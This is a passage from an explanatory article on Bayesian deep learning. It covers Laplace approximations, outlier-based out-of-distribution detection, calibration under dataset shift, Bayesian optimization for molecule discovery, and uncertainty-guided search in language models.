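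The best-known of these methods is Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019. It adds miscellaneous images to the training data and a term to the loss that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all labels on those images. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, and not every loss term corresponds to one, so Kristiadi and colleagues tried four ways of bringing outliers into a Bayesian network.

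The simplest method adds a "none of these" class. A network with ten labels gets an eleventh output with its own weights, and every outlier image in the training data gets the eleventh label. Training uses the usual loss. This is still an ordinary classification problem, so the likelihood is valid and the Laplace approximation works as before. If the network assigns an outlier a high probability for the extra class, the probabilities for the ten real labels must be low.

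The "soft labels" method keeps ten outputs and gives each outlier a label of 10% for every class. It uses a Dirichlet likelihood, a distribution over lists of probabilities. This likelihood works badly for familiar images because their labels contain zeros, whose logarithm is undefined. "Mixed labels" avoids the problem by using the usual likelihood for familiar images and the Dirichlet only for outliers. The last method includes each outlier ten times, once with each label, which reproduces the Outlier Exposure loss up to a constant factor.

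The extra class gave the best detection overall. The table shows the FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with downscaled ImageNet images as training outliers. None of the test outliers appeared in training.

| Test outliers | Ordinary network | Laplace | Deep ensemble | Outlier Exposure | Laplace with extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 34.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 10.0% | 12.7% |
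| Classrooms | 53.3% | 53.8% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 61.2% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Clothing | 42.4% | 43.2% | 30.7% | 26.8% | 15.4% |
| Random noise | 87.7% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 35.1% | 34.9% | 32.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Average | 52.4% | 53.6% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 20.1% |

Laplace alone is slightly worse than the ordinary network. This crude version of Laplace treats all weights in all layers as independent. Daxberger and colleagues found that such versions perform significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. With the extra class, the average error falls from 53.6% to 20.1%. Random noise accounts for nearly half of that improvement, but the error also falls by more than half on house numbers, classrooms, clothing and smoothed noise.

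However, the extra class barely helps with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show different objects from those in CIFAR-10 but look much like them. The deep ensemble does best on these, even though it wasn't trained on any outliers. In the reverse test, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on outliers from CIFAR-10, the extra class makes Laplace slightly worse, at 80.9% against 79.5% without it. These similar-looking images are arguably the most worrying kind for safety, since a person is less likely to notice that they don't belong.

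The paper reports no ordinary network with the extra class, which would be the natural control for measuring how much of the improvement is due to Bayesian treatment. It does test the Outlier Exposure loss with and without Laplace. Adding Laplace changed the average FPR95 from 22.8% to 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.0% to 53.9% on CIFAR-100, but lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 13.2% to 8.8%. The outliers seem to have improved detection, while Laplace improved calibration. Adding the extra class to a deep ensemble gave an even lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10, 17.0%.

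The ensemble was also much better calibrated than the other methods. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network had an ECE of 14.3%, Laplace 8.3%, Laplace with the extra class 6.1%, and the ensemble 1.9%. Laplace removes a good part of the miscalibration with very little computation, but a user with enough compute to train five networks can remove much more of it with an ensemble.

On corrupted images, networks with an extra class for outliers were less well calibrated than networks that used outliers in the other three ways. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that a badly blurred cat looks more like an outlier, so the network shifts too much probability from "cat" to "none of these". They propose measuring calibration only on images where the extra class gets a low probability. That would improve the score, but it would leave out blurred cats that the network should have recognised.

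The remedy also loses the main practical advantage of Laplace, because outliers have to be part of the training and a hospital with a finished classifier would need to retrain it. The extra computation is modest, about the same as doubling the number of images in each training step. Finding suitable outliers may be harder, and Kristiadi and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so for specialised problems such as medical analysis. Synthetic noise made from the training images is a partial answer. With this noise as the extra class, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 26.4%, still about half that of the ordinary network.

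### Whether Bayesian inference should detect outliers at all

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, raise the more basic objection that even exact Bayesian inference need not give high uncertainty on OOD inputs. Their simplest example has only two hypotheses, g and h, which disagree about every possible input. If g generated the data, then enough data rule out h. The posterior then contains only g, so no disagreement remains, even on inputs unlike any in the data.

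A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that what matters is which functions the prior favours. They study infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and allow exact inference in regression problems. With one common choice of Gaussian process, the uncertainty starts out equal everywhere and shrinks only near the data, which is ideal for detecting outliers. The process that corresponds to a ReLU network lacks this property, and its uncertainty does not follow the distribution of the data. Finite-width networks behaved similarly when D'Angelo and Henning approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

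They also argue that predicting well can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one example, the data come from a repeating wave. A prior that favours repeating functions cuts the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but it also makes the model confident well outside the range of the data. That confidence may be justified if the wave continues, but it means the model's uncertainty can't be used to detect these unfamiliar inputs.

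This objection is compatible with the theorems about ReLU networks, which concern only very distant inputs. It also fits the outlier experiments well. If the posterior doesn't contain information about which inputs are unfamiliar, someone has to supply it, for example by training on outliers. The objection is harder to reconcile with the hope that averaging over plausible weights will reveal unfamiliar inputs by itself.

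Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the criticism to almost every detector built on a classifier. They argue that a classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, which may not separate those classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. They argue that Bayesian methods, ensembles, Outlier Exposure and adding an extra class do not fix this mismatch.

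The CIFAR-100 row in the table above supports Li and colleagues. The other rows suggest that their conclusion is too pessimistic in practice, because training on outliers greatly reduced the errors on images that look clearly different. Although they say such a method answers the wrong question, it could be very useful to someone who mainly fears grossly wrong inputs.

Recent evidence also favours Bayesian detection, at least when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary networks with variational Bayesian ones, using entropy (how evenly a prediction spreads its probability) as the detection score. With 500 handwritten digits for training, the average AUROC over four outlier sets was 86% for the Bayesian network and 47% for the ordinary one. With 5,000 digits, the figures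 were 96% and 79%. Part of the gain with 500 digits may reflect a better classifier, since the Bayesian network was also more accurate (93% against 84%).

The advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from weights trained on ImageNet. With 5,000 training images, the average AUROC was 90.5% for the ordinary network and 91.2% for the Bayesian one. Raina and Schmah also tested mutual information, a score that measures only how much predictions differ across plausible weights. It did well on the digits but averaged only 69% on CIFAR-10, far below the ordinary network. They did not test the Laplace approximation, so their results concern Bayesian detection in general rather than Kristiadi's preferred method.

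## What realistic data and decision problems show

Tissue slides that another laboratory prepared slightly differently are a much more likely input to a hospital's classifier than house numbers or random noise. Daxberger and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on this kind of change, using five datasets from WILDS, a public benchmark of realistic differences between training data and later data.

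| Dataset | Task | What differs in the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue slides | Hospital |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Region and year |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Demographic identity |
| Amazon | Classify the sentiment of product reviews | Reviewer |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country |

Kristiadi and his coauthors took trained networks published by the makers of WILDS and applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer. Overall, this made the networks much better calibrated, and roughly as well calibrated as temperature scaling or ensembles of five published networks did, especially on the shifted data. They tuned Laplace and temperature scaling only on data from familiar groups. This made the test realistic in one important way, since a hospital can't tune its classifier on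 slides from places it hasn't encountered yet.

The tie with temperature scaling weakens the case for Laplace, because temperature scaling is simpler. But temperature scaling works only for classifiers. On PovertyMap, where the model predicts a number instead of a label, Laplace can still provide an error bar.

A fixed dataset can't show how well calibration holds up as scanners age, or whether pathologists act on low scores. It also can't show what happens when a model's predictions influence which data it receives next. That feedback is central to the decision problems Kristiadi now works on.

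### Choosing the next experiment

In his 2025 monograph, Kristiadi argues that algorithms built on decision theory are desirable because they can gather information that improves their later decisions, and so need less data. This matters in drug and materials discovery, where experiments are expensive. His thesis, by contrast, was about when a system should defer to a human.

The main method is Bayesian optimization. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate molecules and can afford to test 50. A "surrogate" model predicts each molecule's value, with a mean μ and a standard deviation, or spread, σ. A rule turns these into a score, the laboratory tests the molecule with the highest score, and the result goes into the data for the next round. One common rule is

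score = μ + βσ

where a larger β favours molecules that the model is unsure about.

With β = 1, each molecule's score is its mean plus its spread. Molecule A has mean 0.80 and spread 0.05, so it scores 0.85. Molecule B has mean 0.70 and spread 0.20, so it scores 0.90 and the laboratory tests B. If an overconfident model gave B a spread of only 0.05, B would score 0.75 and the laboratory would test A instead. If B's true value is 0.88, the laboratory would then miss both the better molecule and the measurement that would have exposed the model's mistake.

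Some overconfidence does no harm here, because if a model halves every spread, doubling β restores exactly the same choices. But the rule needs the spreads to be larger for molecules whose predictions are less certain, and changing β can't correct a model that gets this wrong.

Kristiadi's monograph includes a proof that this rule works under certain conditions. Regret is the gap between the best molecule's value and the value of the one tested. If every true value lies within βσ of its predicted mean, the best molecule's value is at most its own score, which is at most the chosen molecule's score, μ + βσ. The chosen molecule's value is at least μ − βσ, so the regret is at most 2βσ. The regret is thus limited by the model's uncertainty, which each test reduces. For common Gaussian processes, the average regret shrinks to zero as the tests continue.

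The guarantee requires a large β. With 1,000 molecules and a 95% guarantee, the formula in the proof gives a β of about 4.6 for the first test and 6.3 for the hundredth. The guarantee also assumes that the surrogate is a Gaussian process and that the unknown function is a typical draw from its prior, so it does not cover a surrogate that is overconfident because its prior is wrong.

### Neural networks as surrogates

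In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) examined whether a neural network with a Laplace approximation could replace the usual Gaussian process. They tested it on two standard two-input functions and on the task of finding a 784-pixel image as close as possible to a given handwritten digit. Every search started from 20 random points.

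The Laplace networks matched or beat the Gaussian process on all three problems. On the image puzzle, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while the networks got close to the digit within a few steps. Tuning the approximation after training worked about as well as tuning it during training and took less computation, which supports Kristiadi's case for post-hoc methods. The networks took longer than the Gaussian process to propose each new point, but the Gaussian process ran out of memory after around 800 steps.

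Kristiadi and his coauthors attribute the networks' success to more accurate predictions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for neural networks as surrogates than for the quality of Laplace uncertainty.

They also describe a pitfall caused by the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks. In classification, the probit formula divides the mean by a term that grows with the spread, so their growth cancels. The optimization rule instead adds β times the spread to the mean. If the mean is 2d and the spread is d at distance d from the data, the score with β = 1 is 3d, so the rule always proposes the most distant point available. Even if the mean falls like −d/2, the score still rises like d/2. The infinite-feature extension, which corrects overconfidence in classifiers, would make this worse because its spread grows like d to the power 1.5 and eventually outweighs any linear decrease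 in the mean.

As a partial remedy, Kristiadi and colleagues recommend bounding the inputs and starting from random points spread across the permitted range. They also suggest using other activation functions, or a rule that keeps the search near the existing data. A laboratory with a fixed list of molecules already has a bounded search, although the search could still favour the most unusual molecules on the list.

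### Searching for molecules

Language models can seem to understand chemistry and still get simple facts wrong. In early 2024, for example, ChatGPT gave the molecular mass of sulfuric acid as 96.07 grams per mole instead of 98.08. In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models are still useful for Bayesian optimization. The researchers searched fixed lists of molecules for better battery electrolytes, drug candidates, laser materials, solar-cell materials and light-sensitive switches, using simulators in place of laboratory measurements.

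In the basic version, a pretrained model converts each molecule's written formula into features, and a small Laplace-approximated network predicts the property from them. The search uses Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the posterior and tests the molecule that this function ranks highest.

Features from general-purpose language models, including Llama 2, tended to do worse than fingerprints, a simple chemical encoding from the 1960s. Features from models trained on chemistry generally did better. MolFormer, which has 44 million weights and was trained on 100 million molecules, slightly outperformed the language model T5-Chem, which has 220 million weights but was trained on only 33 million molecules. Kristiadi and his coauthors suggest that chemical training data matter more than skill with language.

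They also compared T5-Chem with a method that prompts GPT-4 for predictions and estimates uncertainty from how much its outputs vary. On a list of 200 battery molecules, five GPT-4 runs cost $75.81 and found worse molecules than T5-Chem with a Bayesian surrogate, which runs on an ordinary graphics card. T5-Chem was also trained on chemical data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the Bayesian surrogate. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the ranking may have changed.

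The more ambitious version adapts the language model as results come in. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, often less than 1% as many. Kristiadi and colleagues then applied the Laplace approximation to the added weights and the output layer. This beat fixed features on most problems, but it made T5-Chem worse on solar-cell materials, which they attribute to using the same default settings throughout. Fine-tuning and Bayesian treatment of the added weights were tested together, so it was unclear which one helped.

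Cinquin, Lou and colleagues (2025) separated them in *What Actually Matters for Materials Discovery*. Kristiadi is the last author, so he probably directed the project. The study covers eight tasks, six of them from the 2024 paper, and repeats each search five times. In the plain version, LoRA updates MolFormer after each test, and a separate surrogate uses the new features. The Bayesian version also uses a Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty in the LoRA weights.

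On average, Bayesian and plain fine-tuning performed about equally well. The Bayesian version helped on one of the battery tasks and hurt on the light-sensitive switches. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning makes "costly Bayesian fine-tuning unnecessary".

Laplace also did badly as a surrogate on fixed features. Even its best settings failed to match a Gaussian process with middling settings, and no settings worked well on every task. The tanh activation function was best for a drug task and worst for both battery tasks. This sensitivity is a serious drawback in a real laboratory, because searching for good settings uses up the experiments that the method is supposed to save.

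The 2024 study found Laplace competitive with or better than Gaussian processes on most problems, but that result was based on fingerprints. The 2025 study used MolFormer features and a more carefully configured Gaussian process. The crucial setting was the length-scale, the distance over which values are assumed to stay similar. With a popular software package's default of about 0.7, the Gaussian process barely beat random selection. Setting the length-scale to the square root of the number of features fixed this.

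In a rough calculation with 400 standardised features, two typical molecules are about 28 units apart. Under a common bell-shaped similarity function, a length-scale of 0.7 makes the correlation between their values practically zero, so testing one molecule gives the model almost no information about the others. With a length-scale of 20, the correlation is 0.37.

Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design*. After they corrected three faults, including a prior of the wrong width, a basic Bayesian optimization setup got the best overall score on a standard molecule-design benchmark.

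These results are evidence against using Laplace-approximated networks as the default source of uncertainty for choosing experiments, but not against using uncertainty at all, since Gaussian processes are Bayesian models too. The prior seems to be a large part of the problem. Cinquin and colleagues also tried FSP-Laplace, a variant that keeps the same network and a Gaussian posterior but defines its prior over functions instead of weights. It was less sensitive to most settings and competitive with the best Gaussian processes.

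### Large language models

In the 2024 position paper that Kristiadi co-authored, Papamarkou and colleagues object that researchers concentrate on predictive accuracy for large image and language datasets. They say this neglects uncertainty, scientific data, and systems that choose their own training examples or keep learning over time. They think Bayesian deep learning has advantages in all these areas but concede that it still faces challenges. The molecule studies illustrate that good prior beliefs about individual weights are hard to specify and that careful tuning can require data that nobody has yet.

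Computation is a more contested obstacle. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, a 2026 position paper, argues that sampling from the posterior now takes no more computation than optimization-based methods. If that is right, Laplace loses some of its advantage over more faithful Bayesian methods, though it would still be convenient for models that are already trained.

Some of Kristiadi's recent work applies uncertainty to the search for probable text in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible outputs form a tree. Always taking the most probable next token can miss the most probable complete text. For example, a token with probability 0.6 whose best continuation has probability 0.3 gives a total of 0.18, while a token with probability 0.4 and a continuation of probability 0.9 gives 0.36.

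In *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*, Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat searching a language model's tree as Bayesian optimization. Their method uses prior beliefs about the probabilities and samples from those beliefs to decide where to search next. This avoids the computationally heavy simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for looking several steps ahead.

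The uncertainty in this method is about which text the language model would assign the highest probability, not whether that text is true. More computation can remove this uncertainty, but if the model assigns the highest probability to a false answer, a better search will find that answer more efficiently.

Another approach is to search for correct solutions instead, scoring each step with a process reward model, a second model trained to judge partial reasoning. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this on 23 mathematical problems with a small Qwen model. Tree search took more computation but did no better than "best-of-N", which generates several complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The step scores were poor estimates of how promising a partial solution was, became less reliable deeper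 into the reasoning, and generalised poorly to unfamiliar problems.

Errors of this kind accumulate in a search. If the scores retain the correct branch 95% of the time at each step, it remains after ten steps only 60% of the time. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses the scores only on finished solutions. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar failure with another model on school-level mathematics, where ordinary guided search did worse than repeated sampling at some settings. As a remedy, it proposes having the scoring model estimate its own uncertainty.

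The case for post-hoc methods that need little computation applies reasonably well to language models that sort text into a few categories. The WILDS networks for comments and reviews used DistilBERT, a small language model. Last-layer Laplace was easy to add to them, and temperature scaling is just as easy. The 2025 comparison on MolFormer is less encouraging, but it measured success in finding molecules, so it doesn't show whether Laplace would improve the calibration of a chatbot's answers.

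The usual Laplace recipe is harder to apply to text generation. The molecule studies needed only one or two outputs, whereas Llama 2 has an output for each of about 32,000 tokens. Its last layer also takes in 4,096 internal features, so the layer's two Kronecker factors would have about a billion entries in total, roughly 4,000 times as many as for the ten-label classifier described earlier. A large computer could store them, but the extra work would no longer be negligible.

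Better token probabilities would also not directly measure confidence in an answer. A model asked for the capital of France might give a 50% probability to starting with "Paris" and 50% to starting with "The", even if every likely answer named the right city.
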